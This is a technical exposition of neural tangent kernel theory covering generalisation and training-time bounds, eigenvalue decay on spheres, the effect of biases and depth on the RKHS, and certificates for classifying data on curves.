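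If the inputs are pairwise orthogonal, then K = I/2 and the leading term is exactly 2 for all ±1 labels, including sensible ones. Under this kernel, the label of one such input carries no information about the label of another.

Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, object that the bound need not shrink as n grows if the labels are arbitrary. If y lies along the eigenvector with the least eigenvalue μ_min and has length √n, the leading term is √(2/μ_min), which is again at least 2. This is a fair warning against assuming that more data improves the bound. But a bound that shrank for all labels would be false, because it would also shrink for random ones. The bound therefore needs some assumption about the target, which a certificate with a fixed B supplies. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the leading term rises with the share of random labels.

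### Following the error through training

A population certificate gives a bound without any capacity argument. Let e₀ be the initial error as a function on the whole distribution, and suppose for now that training has unlimited data. Then the error after t steps is eₜ = (I − ηT)ᵗe₀. Here η is the step size for the loss averaged over inputs, so it is n times the step size in (I − ηK)ᵗ. Assume ηλ₁ ≤ 1, and write e₀ = Tg + r with remainder r. Then

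eₜ = (I − ηT)ᵗTg + (I − ηT)ᵗr.

The operator (I − ηT)ᵗ cannot lengthen r. Along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, the other term multiplies g by λ(1 − ηλ)ᵗ. To bound this factor, consider t + 1 independent trials that each succeed with probability ηλ. The chance of exactly one success is (t + 1)ηλ(1 − ηλ)ᵗ, which is at most 1. Therefore λ(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≤ 1/(η(t + 1)) for every eigenvalue, and

‖eₜ‖ ≤ ‖g‖/(η(t + 1)) + ‖r‖.

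λ₁ is the only eigenvalue that appears, and it just limits the step size. The slowly decaying components contribute little because T has already multiplied them by a small λ.

If e₀ is in the RKHS but has no exact population certificate, the source condition at s = 1/2 still gives e₀ = T^(1/2)G. The factor is now √λ(1 − ηλ)ᵗ. Since 1 − ηλ ≤ exp(−ηλ), this factor is at most √λ exp(−ηλt), which is largest at λ = 1/(2ηt), so the error is at most 0.43‖G‖/√(ηt). For general s, the bound is proportional to (ηt)⁻ˢ.

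The periodic parabola from the previous section is a function of this kind. The table gives its actual error and the bounds for η = 1 and zero initial output. Each bound uses a certificate of norm √J that keeps the waves with up to J cycles.

| Steps | Actual error | Bound from s = 1/2 | Certificate, J = 15 | Certificate, J = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0055 | 0.0098 | 0.0015 |

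A fixed certificate stops being useful once the error bound falls to the certificate's remainder, but we can choose a different certificate for each t. If J grows in proportion to √t, both terms shrink as t^(−3/4), which is the actual rate for the parabola. Approximate certificates can therefore recover a rate that we cannot get from the RKHS norm alone.

Buchanan and colleagues stop after about L^(39/44)/(mη) steps. Their certificate has norm about 1/m, so the first term is then about L^(−39/44), ignoring logarithms, while the remainder is about 1/L. Greater depth thus reduces both. For labels ±1, a wrong sign means an error of at least 1 in absolute value, so the misclassification rate is at most ‖eₜ‖². (Correctness at every point, which Buchanan and colleagues also prove, takes a further argument.)

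Real training uses only a sample, so a proof must also show that the error on the sample and the error over the distribution change in nearly the same way during training. Buchanan and colleagues do this with at least L¹⁰ samples and a network whose width is polynomial in L. In general, longer training removes more of the initial error but also fits more of the sample's peculiarities, so the number of steps has to balance the two. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions …* (2023) shows that the root-mean-square error for the NTK falls as n^(−(d+1)/(4d+2)) when the target is in the RKHS and the stopping time is well chosen.

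The capacity argument bounds the average of a bounded loss and requires little beyond independent samples, a small norm and a good fit to the training data. The training-speed argument bounds the L² error and gives a time to stop training, but it requires a certificate for the whole distribution and a bound on the difference between the sample and that distribution.

### The trouble with the least eigenvalue

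Earlier convergence proofs did not use the labels at all. Every component of the training error shrinks at least as fast as the one along the eigenvector with the least eigenvalue, so in the linear approximation

‖u(t) − y‖ ≤ (1 − ημ_min)ᵗ‖y‖.

This guarantees an exact fit for any labels, and Arora and colleagues rely on a theorem of this type by Simon Du and colleagues. But the guarantee weakens as the sample grows. For two unit inputs x and x′, using the vector (1, −1)/√2 to bound the smallest eigenvalue gives μ_min ≤ 0.5 − k(x, x′), which is 0.035 at an angle of 10 degrees. In a fixed dimension, the closest inputs in a growing sample become arbitrarily close, so μ_min tends to zero.

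A larger step size cannot compensate. Su and Yang prove that the eigenvalues of the finite network's kernel matrix, divided by n, lie within

√(ln(4n²/p)/m) + √(8 ln(4/p)/n)

of the eigenvalues of T. The largest eigenvalue of the undivided matrix therefore grows in proportion to n, which forces η down to order 1/n. They point out that a sharper rate by Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, of the form (1 − cd/n)ᵗ for a constant c, has the same defect.

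Only labels along the worst eigenvector actually train this slowly. Su and Yang replace μ_min with a quantity that depends on the target. Project the target onto the eigenspaces of the ℓ largest distinct eigenvalues of T. Let λ be the smallest of these eigenvalues, Δ its distance from the next one, and ε the largest error of the projection at any input. With η again the step size for the averaged loss, the root-mean-square training error is at most

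(1 − ¾ηλ)ᵗ + 16√(2 ln(2/p))/(Δ√n) + 2√2·ε,

provided n exceeds 256 ln(2/p)/Δ² and the network is wide enough for the number of steps. For a target with ε = 0, a width of order n log n suffices. The first term shrinks geometrically, much faster than the 1/(t + 1) from a certificate. In exchange, one must know how the target divides among the eigenspaces, and the gap Δ can be tiny. The result also concerns only the training error, so it needs a capacity argument to say anything about new data.

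A sample certificate can remove μ_min from the training bound as well. Let vᵢ and μᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. In the linear approximation,

‖u(t) − y‖² = Σᵢ μᵢ(1 − ημᵢ)²ᵗ · (vᵢᵀy)²/μᵢ ≤ yᵀK⁻¹y/(η(2t + 1)),

by the same argument with trials, now 2t + 1 of them. No eigenvalue of K exceeds tr K = n/2, so η = 2/n is a safe step size for the summed loss. The mean-square training error is then at most B²/(4t + 2), whatever the values of n and μ_min. With B = 3 and n = 1,800, taking 1,800 steps brings the root-mean-square training error below 0.036. The schedule in Arora and colleagues' theorem takes at least 4n² steps, or about 13 million, even before constants and logarithms. The least eigenvalue still enters their proof that the finite network stays close to its linear approximation.

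### A faster rate when the labels fit exactly

The capacity bound shrinks as B/√n, which is pessimistic when some function of norm B fits every label. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, obtain B²/n up to logarithms if the loss is smooth. A loss φ is H-smooth if its slope changes at a rate of at most H as the prediction changes. If φ is also never negative, then

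|φ′| ≤ √(4Hφ).

A steep slope where the loss is nearly zero would take the loss below zero before the slope could flatten, so the slope must be small at any prediction where the loss is small.

The informal argument starts from the capacity bound on the gap, which is 2S·Rad for a loss with slope at most S. Near a good fit, S can be replaced by √(4HL), where L is the test loss. If the best function in the class has zero loss, this gives L ≤ 4√(HL)·Rad, and so L ≤ 16H·Rad². With Rad = B/√(2n), the bound is 8HB²/n. The rigorous version restricts the Rademacher complexity to functions with a small training loss. It adds a factor of log³ n and a constant shown only to be at most 10⁵, so it establishes a rate but not a usable numerical bound. If the best achievable loss L* is positive, the bound also includes a term of order √(HL*)·B/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

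Srebro and colleagues show that for a non-smooth loss, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), the rate can be no faster than 1/√n even when an exact fit exists. The ramp loss is also non-smooth, so their theorem for smooth losses does not apply to it directly. But the squared loss (f(x) − y)² is smooth and is at least 1 whenever f(x) has the wrong sign, so a B²/n bound on the squared loss also bounds the misclassification rate.

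Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, reach the same rate for minimum-norm interpolants with explicit constants and almost no machinery. Let f̂ᵢ be the minimum-norm interpolant of the first i samples, with f̂₀ = 0. To fit one more label, f̂ᵢ₋₁ needs a correction that leaves its values at the earlier inputs unchanged. The cheapest one is a multiple of the part of k(·, xᵢ) orthogonal to the earlier kernel functions. If that part has length sᵢ, then

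(yᵢ − f̂ᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))² = sᵢ²(‖f̂ᵢ‖² − ‖f̂ᵢ₋₁‖²).

The norm therefore rises more when a new label is far from the predicted value. In the earlier example of two unit inputs with inner product 0.9, fitting the label 1 at the first input gives a squared norm of 2 and predicts 0.77 at the second. Fitting the second label as well raises the squared norm by 0.26 if that label is 1 and by 15.4 if it is −1.

Since sᵢ² ≤ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1/2, adding up the equation over the sample makes the right-hand side telescope:

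Σᵢ (yᵢ − f̂ᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))² ≤ ½ yᵀK⁻¹y.

This holds for any sequence of data for which the interpolants exist. With labels ±1, each wrong prediction contributes at least 1, so predicting each label from the earlier ones makes at most ½yᵀK⁻¹y mistakes. If the samples are independent, the expected value of term i equals the expected squared test error of f̂ᵢ₋₁. The expected squared test error, averaged over f̂₀, …, f̂ₙ₋₁, is therefore at most B²/(2n).

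That average covers interpolants of all sample sizes, and Liang and Recht can transfer the bound to the last interpolant only if the expected error does not increase with more data. Without that assumption, they average the functions f̂₁, …, f̂ₙ. The resulting classifier has an expected misclassification rate of at most B²/(2(n + 1)). For B = 3 and n = 1,800 this is 0.0025, compared with 0.1 for the leading term of the capacity bound. This gap is consistent with Zhao's warning in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that uniform bounds can be valid yet numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

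Researchers still use the refinement of restricting the class to functions with small errors. In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) apply it to networks whose weights stay near their initial values during training, in order to test which input variables matter. Their test requires an error that vanishes faster than the earlier order of n^(−1/2), and they obtain one by assuming that the kernel's eigenvalues decay fast enough.

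All of these rates assume that B stays bounded as n grows. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) notes that fitting noisy labels exactly takes a complexity that grows with the sample. If B² grows in proportion to n, then B²/n tends to a constant, and a bound with a large hidden factor is worthless. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, remove the hidden factors for linear models with Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions. They bound the test loss by

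(√(training loss) + √H·C/√n)²/(1 − ε),

where C/√n plays the part of the Rademacher complexity, √H is the Lipschitz constant of the square root of the loss, and ε tends to zero. The gradient features of a neural network are not Gaussian, and Zhou and colleagues show that conclusions from Gaussian inputs do not always carry over. Sharp constants are also no help if the norm grows too fast. According to *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018), the norm of a Gaussian-kernel classifier that overfits noisy labels grows almost exponentially with n, which makes any bound polynomial in the norm diverge.

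## Constructing a solution when the kernel's eigenfunctions are known

All of these guarantees require a bound on the target's norm that does not grow with the sample size. If every input has length 1, we can often find such a bound by hand, because the NTK of a fully connected network then depends only on the inner product u = ⟨x, x′⟩. Expanding the kernel in powers of u gives bounds for polynomials that hold in any dimension and for any distribution of inputs on the sphere. When the inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere, the eigenfunctions have a standard form, and we can use them to determine which targets have a finite norm.

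### The power series

For the two-layer ReLU kernel, π − arccos u equals π/2 + arcsin u, and the series for the arcsine gives

k(u) = u/4 + (u² + u⁴/6 + 3u⁶/40 + …)/(2π).

Each power uᵖ is a kernel because it is the inner product of two vectors, one listing all products of p coordinates of x and the other listing the same products for x′. The function ⟨β, x⟩ᵖ is this kernel centred at β, so its squared norm under uᵖ is ⟨β, β⟩ᵖ. Its norm is therefore ‖β‖ᵖ, which is 1 when β is a unit vector.

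The NTK contains the term cₚuᵖ, where cₚ is the coefficient in the series. Multiplying a kernel by cₚ divides all norms by √cₚ, so under this term alone the norm is ‖β‖ᵖ/√cₚ. Adding the remaining terms can only lower it. To see this, write

yᵀK⁻¹y = max over vectors v of (2vᵀy − vᵀKv),

where the maximum is at v = K⁻¹y. No coefficient in the series is negative, so the other terms increase vᵀKv or leave it unchanged for every v, and the maximum cannot rise. Labels yᵢ = α⟨β, xᵢ⟩ᵖ therefore satisfy

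√(yᵀK⁻¹y) ≤ |α| ‖β‖ᵖ/√cₚ

on every sample, provided that uᵖ appears in the series.

For p = 1 the coefficient is 1/4 and the bound is 2|α|‖β‖. For even p, Arora and colleagues show that cₚ is at least 1/(2π(p − 1)²), which gives a bound of √(2π)(p − 1)|α|‖β‖ᵖ. Both bounds are below 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ, the simpler bound stated in their theorem. The table compares this simpler bound with the one from the exact coefficients for α = ‖β‖ = 1. The last two columns give the leading term of the generalisation bound, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n), for n = 10,000.

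| p | cₚ | Norm bound 1/√cₚ | Norm bound 3p | Leading term from 1/√cₚ | Leading term from 3p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 1/(2π) | 2.5 | 6 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 1/(12π) | 6.1 | 12 | 0.087 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 3/(80π) | 9.2 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The gap between this norm bound and the one from the simple form widens as p grows. The coefficients fall as p^(−3/2), so this bound grows only as p^(3/4). At p = 100 it is about 88, while the simple form gives 300.

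### Sums, quadratic forms and the cosine

By the triangle inequality, a target Σⱼ αⱼ⟨βⱼ, x⟩^(pⱼ), where each pⱼ is 1 or even, has norm at most 3Σⱼ pⱼ|αⱼ|‖βⱼ‖^(pⱼ).

A quadratic form xᵀAx is such a sum, with the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix A as the αⱼ and its unit eigenvectors as the βⱼ. Its norm is at most √(2π) Σⱼ|αⱼ|. Arora and colleagues give Σⱼ|αⱼ| as the order of yᵀK⁻¹y, but it must be the order of the square root, because doubling A doubles the sum but quadruples yᵀK⁻¹y. We can tighten this bound by treating the form as a whole. The form is the inner product of A with xxᵀ, and u² is the inner product of xxᵀ with x′x′ᵀ, so the norm is at most √(2π)‖A‖_F, where ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. When all d eigenvalues have the same absolute value, the second bound is smaller by a factor of √d.

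The two-bit parity task is a quadratic form too. Its label is (d − 1)(x₁² − x₂²), so its norm is at most 2√π(d − 1), or about 3.5d. The margin γ₁ is therefore at least about 1/(3.5d). Ji and Telgarsky's explicit v gives about 1/(4.4d), but it also meets a stricter condition on how far each neuron moves.

For the cosine, Arora and colleagues use the Taylor series of cos⟨β, x⟩ − 1, which contains only even powers, subtracting 1 because the kernel's series has no constant term. Summing the simple bounds gives 3‖β‖ sinh‖β‖, or about 3.5 when ‖β‖ = 1. A constant target is still possible, since 1 = xᵀx is the quadratic form of the identity matrix, but the bound on its norm, √(2πd), grows with the dimension.

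Different powers draw on different terms of the kernel, so for a target Σₚ αₚ⟨β, x⟩ᵖ we can add squares instead:

‖f‖² ≤ Σₚ αₚ²‖β‖²ᵖ/cₚ.

This lowers the bound for the cosine from 3.5 to 1.3 and also covers much less smooth functions. One of Arora and colleagues' examples is z·arctan(z/2) with z = ⟨β, x⟩ and ‖β‖ ≤ 1, whose Taylor coefficients shrink only geometrically. An earlier theorem by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues does not cover this function, because the theorem multiplies the coefficients by powers of a large constant, so their sum diverges.

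The power series gives very loose bounds for targets that oscillate quickly. For ‖β‖ = 10, the simple bound on the norm of cos⟨β, x⟩ − 1 is 330,000, and adding squares reduces it to 66,000. On a circle, where we can calculate the norm from the eigenfunctions, the norm is about 16. The power series doesn't depend on the dimension, so its bound must hold for every d, and the true norm never decreases as d grows because each sphere contains the lower-dimensional ones.

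### The missing odd powers

The series contains u but no higher odd power of u, because max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Each neuron without a bias term therefore computes a linear function plus an even one (a function that takes the same value at x and −x). The same is true of any sum of such neurons, and hence of every function in the RKHS. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, prove this in terms of frequencies, showing that a network without bias terms has no component at any odd frequency from 3 upwards. Even a simple target such as x₁³ is therefore outside the RKHS. Training the second layer as well does not change this, since the same identity applies.

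The failure is easy to miss on a finite sample because, as long as no two inputs are parallel, K is invertible and some function in the RKHS fits any labels. But its norm grows without limit as n grows. For example, suppose the inputs are 51 evenly spaced points on a circle, with labels cos 3θ. At these points cos 3θ has the same values as cos 48θ and cos 54θ, which are even functions, so the kernel fits the labels mostly with these two high-frequency functions. The squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y is about 5,150, compared with 65 for the labels cos 4θ. For odd n it grows as roughly 2n², so the leading term of the bound grows as 2√n instead of shrinking. The interpolant also fits poorly between the points, with a mean-square error over the circle of 0.67, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

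Basri and colleagues observed the same thing in networks. With 2,000 neurons and a trained second layer, a bias-free network fit all 51 points of cos 3θ but swung wildly between them. When they trained the first layer by gradient descent, using 1,001 points, 4,000 neurons and a step size of 0.01, they stopped training on odd frequencies after 1,800 steps because the error had barely moved. For evenly spaced points, the linear approximation predicts that reducing the error to 5% would take about 1.2 million steps.

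The repair is to give each neuron a bias. Basri and colleagues append a constant coordinate to the input, rescale it to length 1 and start the biases at zero. The kernel becomes

(1 + u)(π − arccos u)/(4π) = 1/8 + (1/8 + 1/(4π))u + (u² + u³/6 + u⁴/6 + …)/(4π).

The bias contributes the term (π − arccos u)/(4π), whose series contains every odd power, so every coefficient in the kernel's series is now positive. The norm of x₁³ is at most √(24π), about 8.7, on every sample, and the norm of a constant target is at most √8 in any dimension, but the bound for x₁² rises from 2.5 to 3.5. On the circle, the squared norm of cos jθ is now π²j² for odd j above 1. For even j it is smaller, by a fraction that exceeds one half at j = 2 and shrinks as j grows. With 10,000 samples the leading term is therefore at most about 0.044j.

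### Spherical harmonics and eigenvalue decay

On a circle with evenly spread inputs, the eigenfunctions of T are the waves cos jθ and sin jθ. Their counterparts on a sphere in d dimensions are the spherical harmonics. A harmonic of degree j is a polynomial of degree j, restricted to the sphere, that is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. The constants have degree 0, the coordinates xᵢ have degree 1, and functions such as x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² have degree 2. Harmonics of higher degree oscillate faster, as waves of higher frequency do on the circle.

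These functions are eigenfunctions of T because rotating both inputs leaves u unchanged. T therefore commutes with rotations, so it must multiply all harmonics of the same degree by the same number ρⱼ. The eigenvalue decay then depends on how fast ρⱼ falls and on how many harmonics each degree has.

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that for the bias-free two-layer network ρⱼ is zero for odd j ≥ 3 and otherwise falls as j^(−d). Their kernel trains both layers, but the second layer's contribution falls as j^(−d−2), so the first layer determines the rate. One can trace the exponent to a kink in the kernel where the two inputs coincide. Near u = 1,

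k(u) ≈ 1/2 − √(2(1 − u))/(2π),

and in terms of the angle between the inputs this is a sharp peak with straight sides. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, show that a leading non-smooth term of the form (1 − u)^ν produces eigenvalues of order j^(−d−2ν+1). Here ν = 1/2, which gives j^(−d). The kernel has a matching kink at u = −1. The two kinks reinforce each other at even degrees and cancel at odd ones. A kernel with no kinks, such as the Gaussian, has eigenvalues that fall faster than any power of j.

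The number of harmonics of degree j is

N(d, j) = ((2j + d − 2)/j) · C(j + d − 3, d − 2),

where C is the binomial coefficient. This is 2 on the circle, 2j + 1 on the ordinary sphere and (j + 1)² in four dimensions. In general it grows as j^(d−2), so the number of harmonics up to degree j grows as j^(d−1). If we list all eigenvalues in decreasing order, the i-th one therefore belongs to a degree j of order i^(1/(d−1)), and its size is of order

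j^(−d) = i^(−d/(d−1)).

The decay exponent is b = d/(d − 1). Leaving out the odd degrees changes only the constant. The exponent is 2 on the circle, 1.5 on the ordinary sphere and 1.11 for d = 10. It approaches 1 as d grows but must stay above 1, because the eigenvalues add up to k(x, x) = 1/2. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, count the NTK among the many kernels whose eigenvalues follow a power law. Power-law decay is the usual starting point for deriving faster learning rates. The calculation holds d fixed, so it doesn't describe inputs whose dimension grows with the sample size.

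Training times in real networks match these eigenvalues fairly well. The error along an eigenfunction shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the time to learn a degree-j harmonic should grow as j^d. Basri and colleagues trained networks with biases on single harmonics until 5% of the error remained. On the circle, the time grew as j^1.94 for both a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers. On the ordinary sphere, it grew as j^2.87 for a two-layer network and j^3.13 for a ten-layer residual network (one with connections that skip layers).

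### Targets with an infinite norm

With ρⱼ of order j^(−d), a target has a finite norm only if the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by j^d, is finite. This requires roughly d/2 derivatives. Bietti and Mairal prove that an even function is in the bias-free RKHS if all its derivatives up to some order of at least d/2 exist and are bounded. Two derivatives are enough in three dimensions, but the theorem requires 50 in 100 dimensions, and few realistic targets are likely to satisfy this unless they have a special form, such as a low-degree polynomial.

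No function of finite norm has a sharp step, in any dimension. For two inputs at a small angle θ (in radians), the squared distance between k(·, x) and k(·, x′) is 1 − 2k(x, x′), or about θ/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from the background section, a function that goes from −1 to 1 within that angle has a squared norm of at least about 4π/θ, which is 7,200 at 0.1 degrees. If the data lie on both sides of the step and arbitrarily close to it, no finite norm is enough. On a circle with n evenly spaced points, a single change of label between neighbours requires a squared norm of about 2n, so the leading term of the bound is about 2 or more for every large n. A step in a gap between the classes is not a problem, because a smooth function can go from −1 to 1 where there are no data.

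A target with infinite norm has no exact certificate, but it may still be learnable. Bietti and Bach tested a target on the sphere in four dimensions that equals 1 where ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 0.7, for a fixed unit vector w, and 0 elsewhere. They used kernel ridge regression, which fits the labels while penalising the squared norm. As the sample grew, all the kernels they tried approximated the step at a similar rate, provided the penalty could be small enough. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that the NTK with biases is universal at any depth, so functions in its RKHS can come as close as desired to any continuous target. For targets outside the RKHS, the norm of these approximations grows without limit as they improve.

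### Why depth does not enlarge the RKHS

Making a fully connected ReLU network deeper fills the odd-degree gap but does not otherwise let its kernel express more. Bietti and Bach prove that for every depth L ≥ 3 the eigenvalues fall as j^(−d) at both odd and even degrees, and only the constants depend on L.

The proof follows the kink through the layers. With the usual scaling, a ReLU layer of random weights turns an inner product u into

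κ(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

For u = 1 − t with small t, this is 1 − t plus a term of order t^(3/2), so two very close inputs stay almost the same distance apart. The next layer therefore produces a kink of the same square-root form, and ν stays at 1/2. The kink gets steeper, and the constant in front of j^(−d) grows as L², but two kernels whose eigenvalues differ by at most constant factors have the same RKHS with equivalent norms.

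Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, reach the same conclusion through the power series. They compare the NTK of a network with biases to the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), a standard kernel not derived from neural networks. In both series the coefficient of uᵖ is at most of order p^(−3/2). For a large enough γ, subtracting the NTK from γ² times the Laplace kernel therefore leaves a series with only positive coefficients, which is a kernel. By the argument used above for monomials, any function's norm under the Laplace kernel is at most γ times its norm under the NTK. An earlier result gives the reverse inclusion. A target with a certificate for a deep network therefore also has one for a two-layer network with biases, with a norm larger by at most a constant factor.

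Depth made little difference on real images either. Bietti and Bach ran kernel ridge regression with the NTK on 50,000 MNIST digits and got test accuracies between 98.46% and 98.53% for two to five layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, accuracy fell from 90.65% with two layers to 90.50% with five. They conclude that the kernel regime cannot explain the benefits of depth in fully connected networks. Their theorem does not cover convolutional networks, and it depends on the activation. If each neuron outputs only 0 or 1 and only the last layer is trained, the kink sharpens with every added layer (ν = 1/2^(L−1)) and the RKHS grows. But these neurons have zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the layers below the last.

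## Constructing a solution when the eigenfunctions are unknown

The spherical harmonics are eigenfunctions of T only because the inputs cover the sphere evenly. Many datasets occupy a much smaller and more irregular set. For example, photographs of a rotating object trace a closed curve in the space of all images, and nobody has a formula for the eigenfunctions on most such curves. Buchanan and colleagues proved that a small certificate is enough for generalisation in their two-curve problem. In *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves*, Tingran Wang and colleagues then constructed certificates for a broad class of smooth curves.

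### What a certificate guarantees

The inputs lie on two disjoint smooth closed curves on the unit sphere in d ≥ 3 dimensions, with label 1 on one curve and −1 on the other. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains every layer of a fully connected ReLU network of depth L and width m. The theorem of Buchanan and colleagues holds under the following conditions, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

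- There is a certificate with δ₁ about 1/L and δ₂ about 1/m.
- The width m is of order L⁹⁹, and there are at least L¹⁰ samples.
- The step size η lies between 1/(mL²) and 1/(mL).
- The depth L exceeds a bound that depends on the curves' shape, the density of the data and the logarithm of d.

Then, with high probability, the network's output has the right sign at every point of both curves after L^(39/44)/(mη) steps. At the largest allowed step size, this takes about L^1.9 steps. Correctness at every point is stronger than a small test error because it rules out mistakes under any test distribution on the curves, including one concentrated where training data were scarce.

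After L^(39/44)/(mη) steps, the decay bound from the section on guarantees puts the root-mean-square error at about L^(−39/44), apart from a logarithm.

### From a small average error to the right sign everywhere

A function can have a tiny mean square and still be badly wrong on a short stretch of curve. Smoothness limits how short that stretch can be. Suppose the error e changes by at most Λ per unit of length along the curve, and let M be its largest absolute value. Then |e| is at least M/2 for a distance of M/(2Λ) on either side of the worst point (if the curve is long enough). If the density of the data is at least ρ_min, the mean square of e is at least ρ_min · (M/Λ) · M²/4, and so

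M ≤ (4Λ‖e‖²/ρ_min)^(1/3).

Buchanan and colleagues use an inequality of this kind, with exponents that correspond to Λ of order L^(3/2). With ‖e‖ of order L^(−39/44), this gives M of order L^(−1/11). They choose L large enough that M is at most 1/2, so every output has the sign of its label. Because the kernel changes slightly during training, the trained network is not quite this smooth. They therefore split the error into a smooth part, driven by a fixed kernel, and a rough part whose largest value they bound directly.

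Smoothness also determines how many samples are needed. For a function with slope at most Λ, the average over the sample differs from the average over the distribution by at most Λ times a transport distance, which measures how far the sample's mass must move to match the distribution. For n samples on a curve, this distance shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√n. The proof needs about L⁹ samples to keep the difference small throughout training, and the theorem's statement uses L¹⁰ to absorb constants and logarithms.

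The enormous width comes from the bound on how much the kernel changes during training. This change contributes an error of about (L^65.7/m)^(1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many neurons per layer. To make the error small enough for the rest of the argument, m has to reach L⁹⁹. At initialisation, a width of only order L, up to logarithms, is enough to bring the random kernel close to a deterministic formula at all pairs of inputs.

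### Why depth helps

As an example, suppose the data evenly cover two circles of equal size with a common axis. Let A be the average of the kernel over pairs of points on the same circle, and B its average over pairs on different circles. By symmetry, T multiplies any function that equals a on one circle and −a on the other by (A − B)/2. If the labels are 1 on one circle and −1 on the other, the solution of Tg = y therefore has norm 2/(A − B). As the circles approach each other at a fixed depth, B approaches A and the norm grows without limit. Buchanan and colleagues show that a depth of order 1/Δ is enough to keep the norm of order 1/m, where Δ is the smallest angle between the circles.

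The deterministic kernel explains this. For two inputs at angle ν it is

k̂(ν) = (m/2) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − νⱼ/π),

where i runs from 0 to L − 1, j runs from i to L − 1, and νⱼ is the angle between the two inputs' representations after j layers. The factor 1 − νⱼ/π is twice the probability that a random neuron in the next layer is active on both inputs. The angles start at ν₀ = ν and shrink from layer to layer by the ReLU formula in the previous section. For small angles, expanding that formula gives

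νⱼ ≈ ν/(1 + jν/(3π)).

Identical inputs have k̂ = mL/2. In a deep network, k̂ falls to a plateau at about a quarter of this value for distant inputs. The plateau cancels in A − B, so what matters is the part of the kernel above it, k° = k̂ − k̂(π). For small angles well above 3π/L, the approximation for νⱼ gives

k°(ν) ≈ 3πm/(8ν).

Adding layers makes the peak at ν = 0 higher and narrower but barely changes k° at a fixed angle. On a curve, the integral of k° over the points within distance r on either side of a given point is about (3πm/4) ln(1 + Lr/(3π)). This grows with L however small r is, while the contribution from points at a fixed distance stays bounded. A deep enough kernel therefore acts mostly within a short stretch of curve around each point, but this local contribution grows only logarithmically with depth.

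### Measuring the difficulty of the curves

The required depth depends mainly on four properties of the curves.

- **Total length.** Write ℓ for the length of both curves together.
- **Curvature.** This measures how sharply a curve bends away from a great circle. It is the length of the second derivative with respect to distance along the curve, after removing the component perpendicular to the sphere. A circle of angular radius θ has curvature cot θ. Write κ for the maximum curvature, or for 2/π if that is larger.
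- **Angle injectivity radius.** This is the smallest angle Δ between two points that are at least 0.22/κ apart along the curve. Points on different curves count as infinitely far apart, so Δ is small if the classes nearly touch or if one curve nearly meets itself.
- **Number of near self-intersections.** For a given point x, collect all points within an angle of about 0.21/κ that are at least 0.22/κ away along the curve. Cover them with intervals of radius about 1/κ (1/√(1 + κ²) in the exact definition). The number of intervals at the worst x is N, which Wang and colleagues call the clover number.

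Images can easily produce near self-intersections. For example, a handwritten 1 looks almost the same after half a turn, so the curve of its rotated images passes close to itself. The curve for a handwritten 4 comes much less close to intersecting itself.

Wang and colleagues prove that a certificate exists if no two points on the curves are more than 90 degrees apart, the curves have five continuous derivatives, and

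L ≥ max{exp(C₁ℓκ), (1/(κΔ))^(C₂N), C₃κ¹⁰, P, ρ_max¹²}.

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants, ρ_max is the highest density of the data, and P is a polynomial in 1/Δ, in the total length, and in bounds on the third to fifth derivatives. The degree of P in 1/Δ is at most 24. The certificate's norm is at most of order 1/(ρ_min m log L), slightly better than the 1/m that the conditional theorem requires.

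If N stays bounded, the required depth grows polynomially as the classes approach each other. It depends exponentially on curvature, mainly through the product of curvature and length. A circle of angular radius θ has length 2π sin θ, so its length times its curvature is 2π cos θ, which never exceeds 2π. A small circle therefore does not make the exponential term large, although it still raises C₃κ¹⁰. A long curve with even one sharp bend makes the exponential term large, because the bound multiplies the maximum curvature by the whole length.

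### Building the certificate

The construction first replaces the random kernel with k̂ and the initial error with the two-valued ζ̂, as described earlier. A width of order L⁵, up to logarithms, makes both approximations accurate enough. For now, Wang and colleagues also drop the plateau and assume the data are spread evenly along the curves.

**Straightening the curve.** Let s measure distance along one curve. For two nearby points at s and s′, the angle between them lies between |s − s′| − κ²|s − s′|³ and |s − s′|. Within a short distance r, one can therefore replace the angle by the distance along the curve, which turns the local part of the operator into a convolution:

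(Mf)(s) = ∫ k°(|s − s′|) f(s′) ds′, for s′ between s − r and s + r.

The proof sets r = 6πL^(−0.46). For κ = 1, r must also be at most 0.11, which alone requires about 68,000 layers.

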